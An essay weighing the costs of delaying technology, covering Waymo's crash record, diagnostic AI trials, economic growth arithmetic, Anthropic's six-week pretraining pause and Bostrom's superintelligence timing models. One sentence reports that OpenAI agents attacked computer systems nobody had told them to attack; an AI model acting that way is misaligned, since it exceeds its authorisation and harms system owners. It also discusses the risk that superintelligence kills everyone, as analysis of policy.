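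Airbags have killed some people while saving many more. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, cite estimates that airbags had caused 320 deaths by 2009 and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives from 1975 to 2017. Manufacturers reduced the danger by changing the design after release. But the risk was not shared equally by everyone who benefited, because some early designs endangered particular occupants, such as people sitting out of position.

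### Is "safer than a human" enough?

That uneven burden is one of the main objections to a policy like RAND's. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls "safer than a human driver" a superficial standard, partly because a car can reduce total risk while transferring some of it to other people. If a car prevented ten deaths among its passengers each year but caused four more among cyclists, it would save six lives overall, but the cyclists would never have agreed to the exchange. By contrast, a dying patient who accepts a looser standard for a new drug takes the risk personally.

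Koopman and Widen also point out that a fair human baseline is hard to find. The average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. If those drivers accounted for a quarter of all deaths, a car 10 percent safer than average would be 20 percent more dangerous than the remaining drivers. The car would still save lives if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, as RAND's model assumes. But if careful people switched first and drunk drivers kept their own cars, early release could increase deaths.

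Kalra and Groves also left open whether 10 percent was the right threshold. They wrote that releasing cars just above the human average might be too permissive given what people expect of machines, and that a "middle ground" might save the most lives. Waymo cites their RAND study as a reason not to wait for perfection but does not use a 10 percent threshold. Before each release, Waymo prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

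### Waymo's record

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year of the early release in RAND's scenario, but growth has been much slower than in the scenario. In the simple version of the scenario, self-driving cars would drive 12 percent of American miles by 2026. Early that year, Waymo was driving just over 4 million miles a week, or about one in every 16,000 American miles.

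Waymo's cars were also much safer than RAND's minimum. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95 percent lower, with about three compared with 58 at the benchmark rate.

Waymo's employees produced those figures, but independent researchers found nearly the same result. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 977 incidents that companies had filed with federal regulators from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers counted only the crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo's crash rate per mile was 68 percent lower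 than that of human drivers in the same urban areas, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

Insurance claims are a useful check because they depend on who was liable. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper, reports that the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with the newest human-driven cars. Better brakes and other modern equipment therefore explain little of the difference.

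None of this shows how safe other companies' cars are. According to Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis by December 2025. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo may well be better than average. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. That method covers every company, but it can't measure how often their cars crash.

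### Did use make the cars safer?

Waymo's history only weakly supports the premise that self-driving cars become safer through use. Its rate of injury crashes was already 80 percent below the human rate after its first 7.1 million driverless miles, and 82 percent below after 271 million. Most of the safety gain came before the fleet was large, which RAND expected in its report to be difficult.

Use may have improved the system in a way those percentages don't show. Waymo moved into denser and more dangerous parts of San Francisco as it expanded, and it changed how it calculated the human benchmark. A steady advantage on harder streets could itself be a sign of learning. Teoh and colleagues' data also show Waymo's crash rate falling from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 63 crashes in those two years, so the drop could be due to chance.

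Waymo also trained its software on simulated driving and on years of tests with a person behind the wheel. Nobody has published an estimate of how much each source of experience contributed, so the record doesn't show how long a company that waited would have needed.

### Which human drivers?

The choice of human benchmark affects Waymo's results more than its cars' behavior does. Across cities, Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 59 percent of the injury crashes Waymo is estimated to have avoided.

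Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in the San Francisco area at just 1.27. Their area includes Oakland and other nearby places, and they count only crashes in police records. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, and it raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report. Both approaches are reasonable, and both studies find a large reduction in San Francisco injury crashes. Waymo's analysis finds a 90 percent reduction, and the independent study, which also excludes minor incidents from Waymo's count, finds 76 percent.

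Some remaining differences favor Waymo. Almost half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Other differences may count against it, since a larger share of its crashes happened after dark, when driving is riskier, and neither study could adjust for the time of day.

Waymo's cars often replace taxi and ride-hailing drivers, so a comparison with those drivers would also help, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data. Waymo would probably still look safer against a stricter benchmark. If careful drivers had 25 percent fewer injury crashes than average, Waymo's rate would still be about 76 percent below theirs.

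Crash figures for pedestrians and cyclists are relevant to the worry that self-driving cars transfer risk to people outside the car. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 percent fewer with cyclists. The independent study includes only one pedestrian crash and three with cyclists, too few to confirm or contradict Waymo's figures.

### Too few miles to count deaths

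Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles in total. At the 2024 US average of 1.20 road deaths per 100 million miles, driving that far would lead to about three deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because they are so rare that even this distance is too short for a meaningful comparison.

In Teoh and colleagues' data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about one fatal crash during the 50 million miles studied. They were in none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, not counting any for which it is still waiting for a police report. Even if all three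 were fatal, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time.

A rule that allows release at 10 percent safer would be very hard to apply. To confirm a 10 percent reduction in deaths with 95 percent confidence, a company would need to drive about 29 billion miles, which would take almost 140 years at 4 million miles a week. Kalra made the same point in earlier RAND research, saying that developers "cannot drive their way to safety", as Automotive Fleet reported. Confirming a 10 percent reduction in injury crashes would take only about 90 million miles, but regulators would then have to assume that deaths fell too. That assumption is plausible for Waymo, whose advantage is larger in serious crashes than in minor ones. It could be wrong for a car that handled everyday traffic well but sometimes made a catastrophic mistake at high speed.

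### The freeway ban and the recalls

Waymo's published comparisons all leave out freeways, where it has driven relatively little. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The DMV called the construction-zone incidents an imminent hazard and noted that they had continued after an earlier restriction and fixes in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, Carscoops reported.

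Smart Cities Dive reported that in July the head of an association of state highway safety officials had warned against overreacting to "a single viral video". One of the freeway incidents appeared in a viral clip, but the DMV was responding to a repeated fault. Waymo said nobody was hurt, so regulators acted on near misses instead of waiting for a death. Road workers were most at risk, and they gain nothing from a passenger's faster trip.

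At Waymo's present size, a short ban would lead to very few extra deaths. If a three-month ban kept its cars from driving 20 million freeway miles, human drivers covering that distance would cause about 0.24 deaths at the average national rate. A car that prevented 80 percent of those deaths would save about 0.2 lives, while a single crash into a road crew could kill several people.

Far more people would die if the ban delayed the entire rollout of self-driving cars. In the simple version of RAND's model, the cars eventually save 28,800 lives a year, so a three-month delay to the rollout would lead to 7,200 more deaths. But the ban left Waymo's service on city streets running, and the company would have had to fix the construction-zone fault before expanding on freeways anyway.

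## Claims that slower AI costs lives and income

People who say that slower AI costs lives may mean that a regulator or hospital is holding back a system that already works, or that governments and companies are slowing the development of more capable AI. Trials with patients can show how much harm holding back an existing system does, but any estimate of the harm from slower development depends on a forecast.

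### A system that out-diagnoses doctors

Medical AI has excellent test scores but few results comparable to the crash record that researchers can check for Waymo's cars. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in *Science*. Most medical AI takes in a patient's symptoms, lab results and scans all at once. MAI-DxO works through a case in steps, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It simulates a panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its working diagnosis before ordering more.

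Microsoft's AI diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent.

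An early version of the study, released in 2025, reported 85.5 percent for the system and 20 percent for doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that Microsoft had kept the 21 doctors from using textbooks and other resources they would have at work. The objection was partly right, since access to references closed 14 points of a 61-point gap in the published study. The remaining 47 points are too many to blame on the rules of the test, but Microsoft again tested doctors working alone, whereas a hospital doctor with a baffling case can call a specialist.

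Typical cases matter more than hard ones in a count of deaths. The journal publishes cases because they are unusual, so few patients have anything like them.

In a study that *Science* published in April 2026, researchers in Boston found that an OpenAI model also did better than doctors on emergency room diagnoses (Angelo, 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*). *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) suggests using such models for second opinions, especially early in a patient's care. But *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (HealthDay, 2026) describes another April study that found models were good at the final diagnosis and weaker at listing the possible explanations, which doctors need most when a patient has just arrived.

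### From a right answer to a life saved

Suppose 10,000 people in some country die each year after doctors miss their diagnoses. On Microsoft's more typical cases, doctors missed 53 percent of diagnoses and the system missed 20 percent, a reduction of 62 percent. An advocate could conclude that the system would prevent 6,200 deaths a year and that a three-month delay would kill 1,550 people.

That conclusion holds only if doctors work alone, always follow the system, can cure whatever it finds, and never take bad advice from it. The next table relaxes those assumptions one at a time. The accuracy figures come from Microsoft's study, and the rest are invented.

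| Step | Assumption | Deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | Missed diagnoses fall from 53% to 20% | 6,200 |
| Existing care | Colleagues and specialists had already cut misses to 35% | 4,300 |
| Use in clinics | Doctors consult the system and follow it in 40% of cases | 1,700 |
| Treatability | Half of these patients would live if diagnosed correctly | 860 |
| New errors | Bad advice kills 200 other patients | 660 |

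A three-month delay would then cause about 165 deaths, roughly a tenth of the advocate's figure. That is still a serious loss, and different assumptions could make it several times larger or mean that the delay saves lives overall.

Existing care includes the AI that doctors already have. If they can consult a general-purpose chatbot, the loss from holding back MAI-DxO is only the additional lives it would save compared with the chatbot. The estimated loss should be higher in places with few doctors, because there may be no specialist there to catch a missed diagnosis.

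Whether a better diagnosis extends a patient's life depends partly on whether the disease is treatable. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs whose symptoms improved and then worsened. The medical team suspected the medication wasn't working. The AI model flagged the patient's history of lupus, an immune disorder that can inflame the heart, as a possible cause, and this proved correct. A diagnosis like that can change the treatment, but diagnosing an untreatable cancer a month sooner may spare the patient some tests without extending their life.

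*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* gives figures on use and new errors for an AI tool built into the medical records of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits. In 62 percent of them, the clinician changed nothing in the record after seeing the AI's comments, although many of those visits may have needed no change.

The reviewers judged that the AI had given actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record, so clinicians caught less than half of the harmful advice. In 118 visits, the AI's advice led the clinician to remove a risk completely, which means the tool added about four risks for every seven it removed. These figures are reviewers' judgments of risk, not counts of injured patients, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

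### Trials with real patients

The best test so far of whether such advice helps patients also took place in Kenya. In 2025, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide primary care without being doctors, to work with or without an AI assistant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that, among their 9,691 patients, treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of those in the AI group and 2.0 percent of those in the other group.

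After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the margin of error ranged from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers found no sign that the assistant had harmed anyone. They concluded that it was safe, that it had not reduced treatment failures, and that any benefit was probably modest.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. Treatment failed for only about 20 patients in 1,000, so even a perfect assistant could have prevented only those failures. The low failure rate also makes small benefits hard to detect. A trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 2 percent to 1.6 percent, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Detecting a difference in deaths would require an even larger trial.

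AI has a better record in a narrower job, reading mammograms. In Sweden's MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026, more than 100,000 women had their scans read either in the usual way or by radiologists with AI support. The rate of cancers found between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI-supported readings were no worse, and they cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Where radiologists are scarce, the time saved may help more women than any extra accuracy.

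Advocates of speed can fairly reply that a weak result for an old model doesn't show that a new one would fail. The Kenyan trial ended in July 2025, and AI companies have replaced their models several times since. But advocates still can't use a new model's test scores in place of the missing trial results for that model. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) began their review of the field, *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, from the position that the effects on patients remain uncertain.

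Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but EconoTimes reported that the company had given no start date. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. The study will test diagnoses in a real hospital, but it won't measure whether patients live longer. To find out, a hospital could give the system to a random half of its clinicians, as the Kenyan clinics did, and half the patients would then get any benefit immediately.

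### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of what more capable AI could do for medicine. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. This progress would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases and eliminating most cancer. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a critic of fast AI development, describes a century of science compressed into a decade as the center of Amodei's vision.

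The period covered by that forecast begins when "powerful AI" arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a system that can direct experiments and work on its own for weeks at a time. Amodei imagines millions of copies working together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei repeated the forecast in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also has a personal reason to care about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

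His view of the right speed has changed. The same essay argues that AI companies must slow down, partly because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and partly because a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei's own forecast implies that slowing down would lead to many deaths. If a disease kills a million people a year and its cure arrives two years late, two million people die who would have lived. Amodei sells AI, which gives him a reason to be optimistic about it, but his call to slow down goes against his commercial interest.

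### Why a late model need not mean a late cure

A year's delay to AI delays a cure by a full year only if nothing else is holding the cure up. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with four in the laboratory, seven in trials and one under review. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster and changes nothing else, the drug takes 8.4 years, and even instant laboratory work would only reduce that to eight.

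Amodei anticipated this objection in 2024, arguing that many trials are slow because the drugs in them barely work, and that AI would design better ones. The number of patients a trial needs does fall with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. But a stronger drug doesn't shorten the wait to learn whether it prevents dementia ten years later. To find out sooner, researchers would have to rely on an early sign, such as a change in a blood test, and later trials have often failed to confirm the benefits of cancer drugs that the FDA approved on such signs.

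If trials are the bottleneck, slowing AI for a while might not delay any cures. If AI proposed 300 promising drugs a year and hospitals could test only 100, a queue of 600 would build up in three years. If AI research then stopped for a year, hospitals would keep testing drugs from the queue at the same rate. Patients would lose only to the extent that a drug invented in the missing year would have been better than those already waiting.

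Slow institutions may keep that queue long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. If drug regulators and hospitals are similarly slow, a country could save more lives by hiring reviewers and opening trial sites than by getting its next AI model a few months sooner.

Manufacturing also takes time, as it did with the MRAP. Some new cancer treatments are harder to mass-produce than a truck because the maker has to engineer each patient's cells.

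Getting a drug to the people who need it can take longer than all the other steps combined. For someone in a poor country, the drug's price may matter much more than when it was discovered. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, but ten years later most Africans who needed them still weren't getting them. Amodei conceded in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he was less confident about AI reducing inequality than about AI inventing new technology.

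A delay can still do harm. At first there is no queue, so if the first useful models come a year late, the first drugs do too. AI might also remove some of the bottlenecks by recruiting patients faster or designing treatments that are easier to make. The number of lives lost to a delay therefore depends on which step is slowest at the time, and that can change from year to year.

### What AI might add to income

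Estimates of AI's effect on the economy vary widely. The best-known skeptical one comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy, that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, and that doing so would cut the cost of those tasks by an average of about 14 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade. With extra investment included, he expected total output to be roughly 1 percent higher.

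Goldman Sachs was more optimistic in 2023, forecasting that AI could raise the world's output by 7 percent over ten years. In 2024, Amodei described a much more optimistic "dream scenario" in which poor countries' economies would grow by 20 percent a year.

The forecasters were describing different technologies. Acemoglu left out new scientific discoveries, which are the main source of the benefits Amodei expects. Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs also made their estimates before AI could do a day's work on its own, so the 23 percent is probably too low now. But we can't predict from a model's ability to do a task when companies will reorganize their work around it, and the skeptics may still be right that this takes decades.

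### Two kinds of economic loss

The cost of a delay depends on whether AI makes the economy larger once or makes it grow faster from then on. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If AI would raise that output once by 7 percent but arrives a year late, the country loses 7 percent of one year's output, or $2.1 trillion, ignoring ordinary growth. With a gain of 1 percent, it loses $300 billion. After that year, the economy is as large as it would have been without the delay. Gradual adoption spreads the loss over more years without changing the total, for the same reason that a slow rollout of a life-saving system does.

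Faster growth works differently because each year's growth builds on the last. Suppose AI permanently raises growth from 2 percent a year to 5 percent. If AI comes a year late, the economy grows by 2 percent in the first year and by 5 percent every year after.

| Year | Output, on time | Output, one year late | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31.5 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 10 | $48.9 trillion | $47.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
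| 20 | $79.6 trillion | $77.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 30 | $129.7 trillion | $126.0 trillion | $3.7 trillion |

The late economy is always 2.9 percent smaller than the on-time one, because 1.02 ÷ 1.05 is about 0.971. The gap in dollars keeps widening, and over the first 20 years it adds up to about $30 trillion, or one year's output at the start. But the late economy always reaches a given level of income about seven months after the on-time one would have. Even with the delay, people in year 30 would be four times as rich as their parents were.

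The gap between the two economies lasts only if the faster growth lasts. If AI produces 20 years of rapid growth whenever it arrives, and growth then returns to 2 percent, the economy that got AI later catches up in year 21. The country still loses the $30 trillion, but it loses nothing more after that. Nobody knows whether AI would cause a long spurt or a permanent change in growth, and an advocate who projects the faster growth over centuries is assuming the change is permanent.

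It is also a mistake to turn these sums into deaths. Dividing $2.1 trillion by the $7.5 million value of a statistical life that Rohlfs and Sullivan used for the MRAP gives 280,000. That is the number of deaths a government could justify spending $2.1 trillion to prevent, not the number of people who would die without the money. Poverty does kill people, so slower growth would cause some deaths, but estimating how many requires evidence about what the money would have bought and for whom.

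### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed work on its next model, which offers a test of how much one company's caution slows everyone down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed new laws for AI companies and described steps Anthropic was already taking. One was to postpone the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to guard it better against theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

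The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reached a very different number. Anthropic had postponed one training run while its researchers kept working. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the group's model this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

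Both descriptions can be correct, because a six-week delay matters a lot to a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals but makes very little difference to the world if those rivals carry on. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay set Anthropic back even six weeks, since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and had other uses for its computers.

If dangerous abilities arrive only two or three days later, the useful abilities of the same models should be delayed by about as much. The next table compares a six-week delay with a delay of two and a half days, for a cure and for a one-time economic gain.

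| Benefit | Cost if it slips six weeks | Cost if it slips 2.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for a disease that kills a million people a year | 115,000 deaths | 6,800 deaths |
| A 7% gain in a $30 trillion economy | $242 billion | $14 billion |

Blaming Anthropic for the figures in the middle column would overstate the harm about seventeenfold. Even the figures in the right-hand column are based on the assumption that slower AI, rather than a clinical trial, delays the cure.

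This reasoning could fail in several ways. A hospital that has built its software around Anthropic's models might wait the full six weeks for a better one, because switching to a rival would take longer. A company far ahead of the others could delay some benefits by almost as long as it pauses, since nobody else could supply them. The AI Futures Project modeled progress toward dangerous capabilities, but patients benefit only after a company releases a model and doctors trust it. Better alignment might shorten that last step, in which case a pause could bring some benefits forward.

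Rivals may also follow, as Amodei hopes. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top" in which one company's safety practices put pressure on the rest. If every leading company paused for six weeks and also stopped its research, the benefits could arrive a full six weeks later.

Rules that apply to every new model have a much larger effect than a single pause. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people,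 by 126 days. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily, would delay it by 37 days if it applied throughout.

In those results, the delay is more than twice as long as the wait, because the wait recurs with each model and slower research also makes the next model later. The delay would be even longer if researchers had to stop during each wait, but they keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the cure in the table arrived four months later, about 330,000 people would die waiting for it. The argument that caution causes deaths is therefore much stronger against a rule for the whole industry than against Anthropic's pause.

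By the same arithmetic, if the pause delays the benefits of AI by only two or three days, it gives the world only two or three more days to prepare for the dangers. Supporters therefore have to justify it by what Anthropic does to its own model in those six weeks. Likewise, critics can't consistently call the pause too short to make anyone safer and also blame it for six weeks of deaths.

Lifland's group wants far more than a pause by one company. It argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an agreement with China. If a slowdown delayed the same cure by five years, five million people would die of the disease in the meantime. The group would have to weigh those deaths against the chance that AI built too soon kills everyone.

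## Bostrom's calculation of how much risk is worth taking to avoid delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from aging and disease. Superintelligence might cure both, in which case each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths, but it might also kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed these possibilities in 2003 and again in 2026, and reached very different answers, mainly because he counted different people.

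### All possible people or only existing ones

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if civilization spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has about 10 trillion stars. If each supported 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

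Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though the losses from delay seem to favor speed above all else. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of even a million years would lose only a small part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

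This reasoning counts it as a loss when people are never born. Bostrom noted that if only existing people count, speed matters far more, because they gain nothing from a cure that arrives after their deaths. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, but he did not calculate the right balance. He later calculated it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), considering only the interests of people alive today.

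### Where the 97 percent comes from

The simplest version of the calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left. He also assumes superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying each year is about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

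If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient may die on the operating table, but will certainly die without the operation.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 97 percent depends heavily on counting a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. Many economists discount future benefits. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 40 years count as 18 and the 1,400 years as only 33, so superintelligence offers less than twice as much life, down from 35 times as much.

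Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by using a typical value from health research, which makes a life twice as long about 1.7 times as valuable. But life after superintelligence might be much better as well as longer.

| Assumption about superintelligence | Break-even risk of killing everyone |
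|---|---|
| People live 1,400 more years | 97% |
| Same, but extra years have diminishing value | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Same, and life is twice as good | 72% |
| Same, with diminishing value too | 61% |
| People live 60 more years instead of 40 | 33% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% |
| Same, discounted at 3% a year | 7% |

Bostrom gives the 97 and 33 percent figures, and the others follow from his formulas. The last row may be closest to how a cautious person thinks about a cure for aging. Someone who thinks a cure has a 10 percent chance and discounts the future at 3 percent should refuse any risk above 7 percent, even when counting only people alive today.

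### How long to wait

In practice, developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile, 2.5 percent of people die each year, the constant rate at which people have an average of 40 years left to live.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety research saves more expected life than that year's ordinary deaths take away. The two are equal when the risk has fallen to

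(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate afterward (about 0.0007), and *r* is the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6 percent, which means that, by this measure, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to that level.

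That stopping point is the same whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 95. It falls to 3.4 percent if researchers can halve the risk every year, and rises to 69 percent if they reduce it by only 1 percent a year, because waiting then lowers the risk so slowly.

Bostrom then adds the other considerations. The full tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these cases:

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, all years equal | Best wait, 3% discount | Best wait, also with better life and diminishing value | Risk at launch in the last case |
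|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.6 years | 4% |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 32 years | 58% |

In the fourth row, with all years counted equally, launching at once would give the average person 700 expected years. Waiting 9.4 years would raise that to about 910 because the risk would fall from 50 percent to 19 percent, even though about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch.

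Discounting future benefits favors waiting, because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies in the distant future. If life after launch would be better, that favors launching sooner. Both effects are small when safety research reduces the risk quickly and very large when it does so slowly, as when a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year.

In the same model, if the starting risk is 20 percent, existing people should accept a delay of only about six months to lower the risk by one percentage point. In 2003, Bostrom had calculated that the same reduction would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years if all possible future people count.

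### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom advises moving quickly until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that researchers can learn only a limited amount from weaker systems, but once they have the more capable one, they can study it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work.

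In one of his scenarios, the capable system already exists. The risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years, and 2 percent after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. A risk that starts at 50 percent would fall to about 26 percent by launch.

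Each of those pauses ends exactly when Bostrom assumes that safety research slows down, so their length depends on how long he assumes rapid progress lasts, which nobody can measure yet. If the rapid phase lasted three years instead of 3.6 months, the advice could be to pause for years.

The case for building the system quickly depends on the same assumption. In another scenario, the system is five years away and early research lowers the risk by only 5 percent a year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and developers could get the system immediately, they should take it, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years before it was otherwise due. If the risk starts at 95 percent, they should instead launch five years after the system becomes available.

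Bostrom also modeled safety tests in a version where nobody knows the starting risk. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30 percent of the time. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios. In four of them, it also made the average launch earlier, because passing a test can justify ending a pause that officials would otherwise have continued out of ignorance. Testing helps only if decision-makers act on the results, which the Army failed to do with Patriot.

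Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do harm by pushing work to less careful countries or into secret military programs, or by turning into a permanent ban. He is more supportive of a leading developer using part of its lead to take precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay resembles this, although the company paused before training a model rather than before deploying a finished one.

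### Who should want to hurry

The best date differs from person to person. Under the basic formula, with a risk of 50 percent falling by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 70 years left should want to wait 14 years.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off makes an early launch more attractive. The old and the sick may not live to see a safer launch, and people living in misery have less to lose. The poor also tend to have fewer years left than the rich, even though poor countries have younger populations.

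Bostrom rejects the objection that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, unlike a child killed by a failed launch. Accepting it would make the best wait significantly longer. He argues that old age seems less worth prolonging only because it now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

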